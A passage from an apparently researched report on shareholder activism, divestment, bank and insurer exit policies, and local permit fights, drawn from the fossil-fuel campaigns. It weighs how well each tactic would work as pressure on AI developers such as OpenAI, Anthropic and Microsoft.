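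By the end of 2021, ExxonMobil had raised its low-carbon spending plan to about $15 billion. The plan later reached $30 billion before the company cut it to $20 billion, according to AFP's *ExxonMobil slows low-carbon investment push through 2030* (2025). Even the reduced plan averages more than $3 billion a year, compared with $600 million before the vote. But the categories have changed since then, and the spending depends on government policy and demand. E&E News' *Exxon to cut low-carbon spending by a third* reported that ExxonMobil announced the cut together with higher profit forecasts based on growing oil and gas production.

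ExxonMobil's latest plan, from December 2026, continues in the same direction. The company aims to raise output by about 10% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Targets 5 Million Barrels of Oil Equivalent a Day in 2027* (2026). It also plans to buy back $20 billion of its shares and expand its carbon storage by 20%, according to *埃克森美孚2027增长战略 产量500万桶200亿回购* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

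The emissions targets are a weak sign of change. ExxonMobil (2025) expected to reach its 2030 intensity goals four years early, which suggests that they weren't very demanding. A company can also lower its intensity while its total emissions rise. If ExxonMobil cut emissions per barrel by 20% while output rose from 3.8 to 5.5 million barrels a day, its operations would emit about 16% more. The targets also leave out the much larger emissions from customers burning the fuel. Engine No. 1 argued during the campaign that ExxonMobil's total emissions would rise despite its better intensity, according to a press article it filed as *Schedule 14A*.

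### Whether the campaign failed

The election mostly failed as a climate campaign. Sharfman (2022), in *The Illusion of Success*, argued early on that it would not mitigate climate change, and ExxonMobil's production plans support him. The strongest evidence is the company's targets for 2027 and 2030, which it can reach only by producing more. The Pioneer purchase is weaker evidence. Pioneer was already producing about 0.7 million barrels a day, so the deal accounts for most of ExxonMobil's growth since 2020 but mainly changed who owned the wells.

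But Engine No. 1 had promised investors better use of their money, and on that measure it has a stronger defense. ExxonMobil's *Corporate Plan* (2023) projected average returns of about 30% on the company's investments, with more than 90% of the spending paying for itself within ten years. By the end of 2025, the company was aiming for $20 billion in annual cost savings by 2030, compared with 2019. Even the Pioneer acquisition fits the letter's demand for cheaper barrels, because Permian oil costs relatively little to produce. Shareholders seem satisfied, since Goff and Hietala each won re-election in 2024 with over 96% of the vote, according to PRI's *Board member vote at ExxonMobil*. However, CalPERS, which had helped elect them, opposed the whole board that year over ExxonMobil's lawsuit against two climate investors.

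It is much harder to show that the new directors caused the improvement. ExxonMobil announced a cut of $10 billion a year in capital spending a week before Engine No. 1's letter, and D.E. Shaw wanted lower spending too. Oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which made nearly every oil company look well run. The figures in the 2023 plan are also the company's own forecasts.

The vote appears to have changed little at other oil companies. Chevron faced no such contest, and it also grew through a huge acquisition, buying Hess in 2025. BP had gone further than ExxonMobil toward renewable energy, but its shares did poorly. In 2025, while the activist fund Elliott was pressing for better returns, BP cut its low-carbon spending and returned to oil and gas. Investors who vote for directors because of weak returns will apparently use the same power against a climate strategy that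 lowers returns.

The campaign probably had some effect on ExxonMobil's planned low-carbon spending, since the company increased it fivefold within months of the new directors' arrival. Later increases owed at least as much to the subsidies for carbon capture and hydrogen that Congress passed in 2022. It is very hard to see any effect on how much oil the company pumps. The three directors were always a minority, and the law required them to serve all shareholders, most of whom were pleased with the profits.

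Engine No. 1 changed direction as well. In June 2021 it announced an index fund, with the ticker symbol VOTE, that would hold shares in 500 large companies and use its votes to pressure them. Penner left in 2022, and in 2023 the firm agreed to sell its fund business to the asset manager TCW. In January 2025 Engine No. 1 joined Chevron and the turbine maker GE Vernova in a plan to build gas-fired power plants for data centers, largely to meet demand from AI.

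### What the universal proxy rule changed

The two-card ballot kept shareholders from choosing freely among the candidates. A shareholder who wanted Hietala and Oberhelman, for example, couldn't normally vote for both by proxy. The SEC ended this with its universal proxy rule, which applies to contested elections held after August 2022. Both sides' cards must now list every candidate, so shareholders can pick any combination.

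The challenger still has to pay for its own campaign. It must ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support. It must also normally give the company its candidates' names at least 60 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting, and many companies' bylaws set earlier deadlines. The right to nominate directors comes from state law and company bylaws, so shareholders would keep it if the SEC abolished Rule 14a-8.

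The ExxonMobil count suggests how the new rule could change a result. The votes for and withheld from each Engine No. 1 candidate add up to the same total, 1,665 million, which must be the number of shares voted on white cards. This was 59% of the shares voted on directors. Holders of 1,370 million of those shares withheld support from Runevad, and holders of 447 million withheld it from Karsner. Under the old rule, they generally couldn't give their unused votes to Oberhelman, who needed only 73 million more to overtake Karsner.

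Karsner might well have lost under the universal rule, unless enough shareholders who used ExxonMobil's card had also picked him. The rule seems to help a challenger with one outstanding candidate more than one who wants several seats. It also lets a cautious fund manager vote to replace the weakest director without appearing to take the challenger's side. Challengers still need a good argument. In 2024, the investor Nelson Peltz's fund controlled about $3.5 billion of Disney stock but won no seats on Disney's board, even though every shareholder could have voted for him on either card.

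### Contests at AI companies

Outside investors could legally win a similar board election at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. All three companies have one vote per share, and no insider holds a majority. Insiders at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic could still block any outside candidate, however well the ballot is designed.

| Condition at ExxonMobil in 2021 | Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia today |
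|---|---|
| One vote per share | Met |
| No dominant holder | Met, though Jeff Bezos' stake in Amazon could decide a close vote |
| Years of weak returns | Not met |
| A gap in the board's expertise | Possibly in AI safety, but not in technology |
| Willing pension funds and fund managers | Partly met, but the largest managers are more cautious than in 2021 |

Strong returns weaken a challenger's case because they change what caution costs. A simple way to put the choice facing a shareholder is:

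*gain from new directors = (p × L) − c*

Here *p* is how much the new directors would lower the chance of a disaster, *L* is what the disaster would cost the company's shareholders, and *c* is what the directors' caution costs the shareholders. At ExxonMobil, *c* was arguably negative, because canceling an $87-a-barrel project would probably save money even without a climate policy. Shareholders could therefore gain even if *p* was zero.

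Suppose instead that new directors at Microsoft would delay a profitable AI product to avoid an accident that would destroy half the company's value, and that the delay would cost 2% of that value. Shareholders would come out ahead only if the delay lowered the chance of the accident by more than four percentage points. A challenger could point to losses in ExxonMobil's accounts, but would have no such evidence at Microsoft for an AI accident that hasn't happened. The company's success also makes its existing directors look competent. When ISS judges a contest for a minority of seats, it first asks whether the challenger has shown that the company needs to change, and only then which candidates are best.

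A gap in the board's expertise would also be harder to find than it was at ExxonMobil. Microsoft's directors have included Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, and Amazon appointed the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2024. A challenger would have to argue that a board can understand AI well and still lack anyone with experience in preventing catastrophic accidents. The most promising candidate might be someone who has run safety at an airline or nuclear operator and knows the technology business, rather than a well-known critic of AI.

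The fund managers that decided the ExxonMobil election would be harder to persuade now, partly because of the antitrust suit over coal. Vanguard also split its voting between two teams in January 2026, and it lets investors in some funds choose to have their shares voted automatically with a company's board. A challenger who needs Vanguard's votes therefore has to persuade more people, some of whom have already chosen to support the board.

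These obstacles would shrink if one of the companies spent heavily on AI for years and earned little from it. A challenger could then follow Engine No. 1's approach and nominate directors who would stop the least profitable projects, which might also slow the race to build more capable models. But these directors would owe their seats to investors who wanted better returns, so they would have little reason to hold back a dangerous model that made money.

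## Divestment and the cost of capital

Engine No. 1 asked ExxonMobil's shareholders to keep their shares and vote them, but a much larger movement has asked investors to sell. Since about 2011, institutions with more than $40 trillion in assets have promised some form of fossil-fuel divestment. Their fossil-fuel holdings were comparatively small, though, and selling them has made almost no difference to what oil companies pay for capital. The better argument for divestment is that it damages an industry's reputation. AI developers might be easier targets than oil companies because some developers need enormous amounts of outside money.

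### From college campuses to $40 trillion

Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania were among the first to ask their trustees to sell coal, oil and gas shares. The idea spread after July 2012, when the writer Bill McKibben promoted it in Rolling Stone. According to *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), McKibben's group, 350.org, wanted institutions to stop making new investments in fossil fuel companies immediately and sell their existing holdings within five years. The campaign's model was the 1980s boycott of companies that did business in apartheid South Africa.

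Common Dreams (2015) reported that by December 2015, more than 500 institutions with $3.4 trillion in assets had made some kind of commitment to divest from fossil fuels. CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025) counts 1,667 institutions with $40.76 trillion. Universities have been especially willing to divest. Times Higher Education's *Global university fossil fuel divestment ‘nearing tipping point’* (2024) found that nearly two-thirds of those in one of its rankings had said they would, though universities choose whether to enter that ranking.

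The trillions include everything these institutions own, even their government bonds and office buildings. Stand.earth, the advocacy group that keeps the count, told CleanTechnica that the count covers any institution committed to "some level" of divestment. In 2015, for example, the University of California decided to sell about $200 million of coal and tar sands holdings. The campaign's total rose by the full $98 billion that the university managed, according to Mother Jones' *Just How Big Is the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement?* (2015).

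Nobody knows how much the institutions have sold. Ellen Dorsey, one of the movement's organizers, used the industry's weight in the S&P 500 to guess that fossil fuels made up 3 to 7% of their assets (Sustainable Brands, *How Much Are Divestment Pledges Worth?*). That share of their current total assets would be $1.2 trillion to $2.9 trillion. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because many pledges cover only coal and much of the money was never in shares.

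*Divestment From Fossil Fuels* (Trouvé and Naef, 2025) looked for sales in about 30 million reported holdings in 312 large fossil fuel companies between 2004 and 2021. Some churches, universities and public funds had sold all their holdings, including Catholic investors after Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the climate. But large investors in general sold mainly when energy prices fell, and very few cut their holdings over the long term because they expected stricter climate policy. The records are incomplete for small investors, because a drop below the reporting threshold can look like a sale.

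### Why a sale barely hurts the company

A company raises money when it issues a share. When a university later sells that share, the buyer pays the university and the company receives nothing. Divestment can still hurt the company indirectly. If enough investors refuse to own its shares, the price has to fall to attract others, and the company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. This raises its cost of capital, so some projects are no longer worth doing.

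Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large this effect should be. Their formula for the extra return that investors demand from shunned companies, compared with the rest of the market, is approximately:

*rise in cost of capital = M × V × [g ÷ (1 − g)] × (1 − ρ²)*

- *M* is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets. Berk and van Binsbergen use 6%.
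- *V* is the shunned companies' share of the stock market's total value. They use 27%, the part of a broad American index that a well-known social index leaves out.
- *g* is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse to own those companies. They use 2%, from the share of mutual fund money in socially responsible funds.
- *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of the shunned companies and those of the others. It would be 1 if the two groups always moved together, and they measure it at 0.93.

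With these numbers the formula gives:

*6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) = 0.0045%*

That is a little under half a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). A company raising $10 billion would have to earn its investors about $450,000 more a year. If they already expected 8%, or $800 million a year, the increase would be too small for the company to notice.

Divestment has little effect on the cost of capital for two reasons. When 2% of investors sell, the other 98% only have to increase their holdings of the shunned shares by about 2%. They also need only a small discount to do so, because shares that rise and fall with the rest of the market add little risk to a portfolio that already contains many of them. Even if a third of investors refused to own the shares, the cost of capital would rise by only about 0.11 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate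 that more than 80% of investors would have to refuse in order to change what companies do.

The model assumes that other investors will buy whatever the divesting investors sell at a low enough price. Real investors are less flexible, so the true effect could be larger. But Berk and van Binsbergen found that the share prices of companies that joined the social index between 2002 and 2021 rose by just 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coal might be an exception. Ansar and colleagues expected divestment to hurt coal companies more than oil companies, because coal shares trade less and buyers are harder to find.

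### South Africa and the dirtiest companies

The boycott of South Africa, which inspired the fossil-fuel movement, had a similarly weak effect on share prices. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and corporate withdrawals from the country had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with operations there.

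"The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets" found that the boycott of South Africa had little visible effect on the share prices of companies operating there. It explains this partly by how little business those companies did in the country. A firm that earned 1% of its profits there had little to lose, so the result is a poor guide to what would happen to a company whose whole business was targeted. The result also doesn't show that the boycott failed politically. Campaigners helped create the pressure that led Congress to impose sanctions on South Africa in 1986 and several large American banks to stop making new loans there around the same time.

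If divestment did make capital expensive for polluters, it might backfire. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that higher financing costs made heavy polluters dirtier, while lower costs barely changed the emissions of companies that were already clean. This makes sense if a company short of money keeps its old plants running and puts off cleaner ones that would take years to pay for themselves.

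According to The Evidence-Based Investor, each percentage point added to a heavy polluter's cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales. Emissions per dollar of sales can rise just because sales fall, so this doesn't prove that total emissions rose. At Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate of half a basis point, divestment would have added only about 30 kilograms per million dollars of sales. So if divestment is too weak to help the climate, it is also too weak to do much harm by raising polluters' cost of capital.

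### When voting beats selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, used a mathematical model to compare selling shares with voting them. In the model, each company can pay to stop polluting, and some investors care, at least slightly, about the people the pollution harms.

Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on a cleanup that would prevent $3 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns one hundred-millionth of the company would lose $10. If she values a stranger's dollar at a millionth of her own, the $2 billion net benefit to society is worth $2,000 to her, so she votes for the cleanup. If most shareholders are like her, the proposal passes. The same shareholder probably wouldn't sell her shares in protest, because selling would leave her with a less balanced portfolio and other investors would buy most of the shares that protesters sell.

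In the model, nobody sells unless the most concerned investors are together willing to bear most of the cleanup's cost. Selling can also push companies into cleanups that cost more than they are worth. But if most investors are completely selfish, they will vote against every cleanup, so selling works better than voting, though still not very well.

These results depend on a binding vote and on everyone agreeing about how much harm the company does. AI developers don't offer such a vote, because founders control the votes at several of them and most shareholder proposals are advisory. Investors also disagree widely about the harm AI might do. The model is therefore a good reason to prefer voting to divestment at an ordinary listed company, but a much weaker one at Meta or Anthropic.

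Broccardo and colleagues also consider their model's biggest limitation to be that investors never change their minds about what matters. They accept that divestment is better publicity than a vote. Journalists cover a vote's announcement and its result, but they can write about divestment every time another famous university joins.

### Stigma

Ansar and colleagues thought divestment's power came from this publicity. When respected institutions sell their shares, an industry can become disreputable, as tobacco did. Job applicants and suppliers may then avoid it, and politicians have less to lose by regulating it. Even investors who don't care about the climate will pay less for the shares if they expect new laws to reduce profits.

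The prospect of a carbon tax could affect a company's value far more than the share sales themselves. Suppose investors think an oil field has a 90% chance of earning $10 billion, and the prospect of a carbon tax lowers that chance to 80%. The field's expected profit falls from $9 billion to $8 billion, or 11%. By comparison, if share sales add half a basis point to the cost of capital of a company with steady profits, and its investors require an 8% return, the company's value falls by about 0.06%.

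The evidence that divestment creates such expectations is suggestive at best. Ansar and colleagues found that almost every earlier campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco and South Africa, had succeeded in lobbying for restrictive laws. But the tobacco industry also faced lawsuits from state governments and a hostile Food and Drug Administration, and only about 80 institutions sold substantial amounts of tobacco stock. Public anger could have led to both the laws and the stock sales.

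The best evidence on fossil fuel divestment concerns its effect on public debate. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied American news coverage of climate change and concluded that McKibben's radical demand made milder ideas seem more reasonable. The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* calls this a "radical flank effect". Coverage of stranded assets, meaning oil and coal reserves that climate policy could make worthless, grew along with coverage of divestment. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman said that few journalists had previously written about such reserves or about cap-and-trade. That is plausible for stranded assets but hard to accept for cap-and-trade, which Congress had fought over publicly in 2009 and 2010. The negotiations that led to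 the 2015 Paris Agreement would also have increased coverage of climate policy even without the campus campaigns.

Divestment campaigns have changed some laws, but mostly laws about who may own fossil fuel shares. In 2015, California required its two big state pension funds to sell their shares in companies that mine coal for power plants. In 2018, Ireland required its national investment fund to sell its shares in all fossil fuel companies. Neither law limited fossil fuel production. Texas responded to divestment in 2021 by restricting state business with financial firms it judged to be boycotting energy companies, so stigmatizing an industry can also lead to laws that protect it.

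Recruitment is even harder to interpret. By one widely quoted count, American undergraduate enrollment in petroleum engineering fell by about 75% between 2014 and 2023. The divestment movement was growing then, but the price of oil also crashed in 2014 and companies laid off thousands of engineers. Enrollment had fallen after earlier crashes too.

Still, companies seem to care about exclusion even when it would cost them almost nothing. In the letter experiment described earlier, more companies promised an emissions target when warned that an index might drop them. Berk and van Binsbergen's results suggest that leaving the index would hardly have moved their share prices, so embarrassment probably explains more of the response than money does.

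Divestment also places some burden on the institutions that sell. In *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) argue that universities should commit never to divest, because it makes their endowments harder to manage and is unlikely to achieve its social aims. The added difficulty was fairly small for fossil fuels. Ansar and colleagues estimated that fossil fuel shares made up 2 to 3% of American university endowments.

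### Who pays for AI

AI developers get their money from a wider range of investors than oil companies do, and universities supply little of it directly.

| Source of money | Examples | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and cloud partners | Google, Nvidia and Broadcom at Anthropic | A better customer elsewhere |
| Private investment firms | Sequoia and Altimeter at Anthropic, Coatue at OpenAI | Doubts about returns, or complaints from the pension funds and endowments whose money they invest |
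| Sovereign funds | Singapore's GIC and Temasek at Anthropic | A change in their government's priorities |
| Public shareholders | Buyers of Anthropic's listed shares | Price, or their own principles |
| Index funds | Holders of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Only a change to the index |

Several of these groups had invested in Anthropic before it went public. Its May 2026 funding round included GIC, Temasek and the three companies that make nearly all the high-speed memory used in AI chips, according to Silicon Canals. Roytburg (2026) reported that D.E. Shaw, the hedge fund that had pressed ExxonMobil to spend less, also took part. Small savers had a stake through Baillie Gifford US Growth, a London-listed investment trust. Anthropic made up 7.5% of the trust's assets, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* (2026).

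Anthropic's share sale in November was far larger. Zinner puts the total at nearly $120 billion, including $26 billion in shares that seven chip and cloud companies bought in a private sale alongside the public one. Google paid about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Some of the $26 billion wasn't additional money, because Google and the chipmaker AMD had already agreed to finance Anthropic later, and their purchases reduced those commitments by $12.5 billion.

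Suppliers have an unusual reason to invest in Anthropic, because part of their money comes back to them as sales. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Anthropic had about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and the buildings to house it. A supplier that tried to slow Anthropic down by refusing to invest would give up some of its own future sales. Campaigners who wanted a supplier to refuse would have to pressure Google or Broadcom directly.

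### OpenAI's unfinished round

OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. In September 2026 it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes reported that it later cut its targets to at most $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected. By early November it had raised a first installment of $11 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). By December it still had not raised the rest.

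*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates and Coatue were leading the round, and that OpenAI also planned to approach wealthy individuals and the firms that manage rich families' money. That doesn't seem to have gone well. In *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, Faisal (2026) reports that one financial adviser said no wealthy client had shown interest and existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

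Investors reportedly objected to OpenAI's price and its need for cash, rather than to the risks of its technology. The price had become harder to defend after Anthropic's listing valued that company at $1.5 trillion, down from early talk of $2 trillion. So the round isn't an example of divestment, but it shows that a leading AI developer can run short of willing investors, which rarely happens to an oil company of ExxonMobil's size.

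### Whether AI developers are more exposed than oil companies

ExxonMobil pays for its drilling out of profits and has enough left over to buy back its own shares, which become cheaper if divestment lowers the share price. OpenAI needs new money from investors, so an investor who refuses leaves it with less to spend.

Raising the price of that money still isn't a promising goal for campaigners. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI's owners give up 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, instead of 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives a similarly small figure for a listed developer. Suppose the developer makes up 2% of the stock market, its shares are twice as volatile as the market, and their correlation with other shares is only 0.5. The full formula then multiplies the result by four, the square of the relative volatility. If a tenth of all investors refused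 to own the developer, its cost of capital would rise by about four basis points. On the $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its sale, that is $47 million a year, compared with the $16.8 billion the company took in during a single quarter.

The amount of money on offer matters more. A boycott reduces what a company can raise only if it removes the surplus:

*share of investors' money that must drop out = 1 − (money needed ÷ money on offer)*

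If investors offer $40 billion to a company that wants $20 billion, it can lose half of that money and still raise the full amount. If they offer $21 billion, losing 5% leaves it short. By December, OpenAI had secured $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, so each further refusal reduced the amount it could raise unless it lowered its price again or found a replacement investor.

An AI company that lost an investor to divestment could probably find another. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely stops it, because plenty of other investors will fund it. Bank lending to fossil fuel companies gives this some support. When some banks cut back, total lending stayed the same, the researcher Nadia Ameli told DW. Replacing an investor in a private AI company is harder, because there are fewer investors who can put in billions than banks that can lend to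 an oil company. But those investors include chip suppliers, which want OpenAI to keep buying chips.

OpenAI depends heavily on outside money, which makes it more exposed to divestment than an oil major, mainly when other investors are already nervous. The same was true of Anthropic until it went public. The cash it kept from the share sale is more than one and a half times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 2026, so it can ignore most boycotts for a while. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have profitable businesses to support their AI work, so they are closer to ExxonMobil's position.

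Campaigners also have little influence over the investors who matter most. A student protest can put pressure on a university's trustees but not on an Emirati fund. And if a boycott did leave a developer short of money, the developer might cut safety research before the products that bring in revenue, much as the polluters Hartzmark and Shue studied got dirtier when their cost of capital rose. Nobody has measured this at AI developers, but it is a serious risk for a campaign whose aim is safety.

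Stigma could matter more, because AI developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, a boycott works better when the target can't easily replace the people who join it, so a boycott by highly skilled workers is more likely to succeed than one by consumers. A few hundred researchers who refused to work for a developer would be much harder to replace than a few hundred shareholders. Divestment by leading universities, where many of those researchers train, might make such refusals more common, though there is little evidence of this effect among petroleum engineers.

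### Selling shares over AI

Some investors have sold shares over particular uses of AI. The Norwegian asset manager Storebrand, one of the first investors to sell its shares in coal companies, disclosed in October 2024 that it had sold about $24 million of stock in Palantir, an American data-analysis and AI software company. It was concerned that Palantir's work for Israel in the occupied Palestinian territories could involve Storebrand in violations of international law. Palantir's shares rose sharply over the following year, so the sale did not deprive the company of capital. Storebrand's objection was to one customer's use of the software, so Palantir could have addressed it without giving up AI.

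A pledge not to invest in any company that trains powerful AI models would be much more expensive to keep than a fossil-fuel pledge. It would exclude Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which make up a large part of the American stock market. An endowment that left them out could earn far higher or far lower returns than its peers in any given year, and its trustees would have to explain the difference.

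A narrower pledge to buy no new shares from Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX would cost an endowment much less. It would also apply when a developer is raising money, which is when refusal has the most direct effect. But an endowment that made this pledge and kept its shares in Google and Microsoft would still own part of two companies that put billions into those developers.

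## Building sites, lenders and insurers

A large industrial project needs a permit and usually a loan, and the lender requires insurance. Officials, banks and insurers can refuse these even if the owner is not publicly traded and has no well-known brand. Environmentalists had considerable success against coal by pressing for such refusals. Neighbors of proposed data centers are now using the permit process against the AI industry, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

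### How Beyond Coal closed plants

In the early 2000s, a White House task force called for 200 new coal plants, and volunteers and lawyers from the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, opposed the proposals one by one. Grunwald reports in *Can the war on coal still be won?* that they stopped almost all of the plants, helped by the 2008 financial crisis, which reduced utilities' need for new plants. The club then turned to closing old plants, and Michael Bloomberg gave it $50 million to launch Beyond Coal as a formal campaign in 2011.

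Much of the fighting took place before state utility commissions, which set many utilities' rates. When an old coal plant needs new pollution controls, its owner asks the commission for permission to charge customers for them. Outside groups can often join the case, examine the utility's figures and question its executives under oath. The Sierra Club used these hearings to argue that customers would pay less if the utility closed the plant and got its power elsewhere. It also challenged plants in court and before environmental agencies. Stricter permits made old plants more expensive to run, which strengthened the cost argument.

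In 2015 Oklahoma Gas & Electric sought the largest rate increase in the state's history, partly to upgrade an inefficient coal plant. The Sierra Club's lawyer, Kristin Henry, got an executive to admit that the plant's coal already cost more per kilowatt-hour than Oklahoma wind power and that the utility's forecast assumed no new coal regulations for 30 years. Henry never mentioned the climate. Lawyers for Walmart, the state's hospitals and a group of factories, one of them owned by Koch Industries, made the same case about rates.

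The commission rejected the upgrade, then reversed itself under political pressure. Henry won an appeal in the state supreme court in 2018, but the utility had gone ahead with the work, and the commission eventually let it charge customers for it. The Sierra Club was apparently right about the costs, though. According to a report by the club that Grunwald cites, the plant earned $1.2 billion less over five years than the utility had predicted.

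The campaign to close coal plants has often succeeded. Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal* counts 390 plants as "retired/proposed to retire" and 140 as still active. The first number includes plants that utilities have only promised to close, and some utilities are now breaking those promises. Operators planned to retire 8.5 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2025 but retired only 2.6, the least since 2010, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). Emergency orders from the Department of Energy kept several plants available, and expected demand from AI data centers has given utilities another reason to delay retirements.

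### How much cheap gas did instead

Coal plants were closing for several reasons, and researchers disagree about how much the Beyond Coal campaign contributed. In *Kicking Ash*, Drake and York (2021) statistically modeled how long American coal units lasted and what shortened their lives. Between January 2008 and September 2016, 348 units closed or switched to gas. Drake and York reported in The Conversation that being a Beyond Coal target shortened a unit's life by an average of just over two years, more than any other factor they studied. A federal rule on air pollution that crosses state lines shortened it by about 21 months and affected more units. Low gas prices had no significant effect.

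Other economists attribute coal's decline almost entirely to cheap gas. Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock (2018), in *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors*, estimated that the falling price of gas relative to coal explained 92% of the drop in American coal production from 2008 to 2016, and environmental rules another 6%. This result doesn't directly contradict Drake and York's, because production can fall without closures if utilities run their coal plants for fewer hours. But Linn and McCormack (2019), in *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation*, studied closures and attributed nearly all of them to gas prices and electricity demand.

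Beyond Coal also targeted the least efficient plants, which were the most likely to close anyway, so some of the two years may reflect a good choice of targets. But cheap gas doesn't close a plant whose owner can pass its losses on to customers, and somebody had to show the commission the comparison. The most plausible reading is that gas made most of the closures possible and the campaign brought many of them forward. The campaign would have achieved far less against plants that were still cheap to run.

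### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Campaigners have also pressed banks to stop financing coal. Urgewald, a German group, publishes a list of coal companies, and Reclaim Finance, based in France, tracks and scores banks' coal policies. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) tested whether such policies made any difference. They collected 126 policy statements that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021, and matched the banks with 486 coal companies and almost 20,000 loans and bond issues.

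Few policies ban all business with coal, so Green and Vallee scored each from 0 to 1 by the share of a standard list of deals it would rule out. The Japanese bank MUFG refused to finance new coal power plants and mountaintop mines, and scored 0.14. Barclays, a British bank, was also phasing out lending to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal, and scored 0.93. They then calculated how exposed each coal company was:

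*exposure = sum of (each bank's share of the company's 2009–2013 financing × the strength of that bank's policy)*

A company that had raised 60% of its money through Barclays and 40% through MUFG would have an exposure of 0.61 once both banks' coal policies were fully in force. The test is fair because companies formed these banking relationships before the policies existed. Green and Vallee could then compare more and less exposed companies of similar size in the same country.

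A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut a company's borrowing by about 20% a year. Small companies and mining companies lost the most. Green and Vallee found no sign that the companies made up the difference by borrowing from new banks or selling shares. After 2015, the same increase in exposure also made a coal plant 41% more likely to close in a given year, which would raise a 2% closure rate, for example, to about 2.8%. Exposure didn't predict closures before 2015, when hardly any bank had a policy, so it's less likely that these banks had simply lent to weaker companies.

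The effect on the climate is less certain. The working paper version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of emissions, and the published version lowered this to 0.62 gigatons. Green and Vallee had warned that the first figure left out emissions from whatever replaced the coal power, and that counting these emissions could halve the estimate.

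Even so, this is a much bigger effect than the half a basis point that Berk and van Binsbergen calculated for divestment. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy the shares a university sells, but a bank has to study a mine and its owner before lending, so a borrower can't replace its bank quickly. Banks with coal policies had also been providing about 60% of the industry's debt, which left borrowers with fewer alternatives. Borrowers seem to manage when only a few lenders withdraw. Green and Vallee cite a study of a federal effort to make banks drop certain borrowers, which found that those borrowers fully replaced the lost loans.

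The policies also did not end coal lending. Commercial banks provided more than $385 billion to the industry in the three years after the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, according to Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025). Companies tied to banks with strict coal policies can borrow less while other companies borrow more.

Insurers came under similar pressure. AXA stopped insuring new coal plants in 2017, and in 2019 Chubb became the first big American insurer to restrict its coal business. There is less evidence about what this achieved than there is for banks. The Carmichael mine in Australia shows that a project can go ahead on a smaller scale after banks and insurers refuse to support it. When banks declined to finance the mine, its Indian owner, Adani, paid for it itself and scaled it down. Adani originally planned a mine that would eventually produce 60 million tonnes of coal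 a year, while the smaller version would start at 10 to 15 million. Many insurers also refused to cover the mine, but it began exporting in 2021.

### The fight over data centers

Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. *Q1 2026*, by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks the opposition and sells its research, reports that the number of active groups more than doubled in one quarter. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, gives the number of groups as 833, in 49 states. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. For the third quarter, Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports a narrower count by the climate consultancy Relae, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives the value of the halted investment.

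| Quarter | What the count includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second, 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third, 2025 | Stopped by local opposition | 7 | |
| Third, 2026 | Stopped by local opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

The last two rows can't be compared with the first two, because a delayed project may still open. The dollar values come from developers' plans, and some of those projects might have failed for lack of power or customers. The industry overall has kept growing. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the cancellations as real but "not the whole story".

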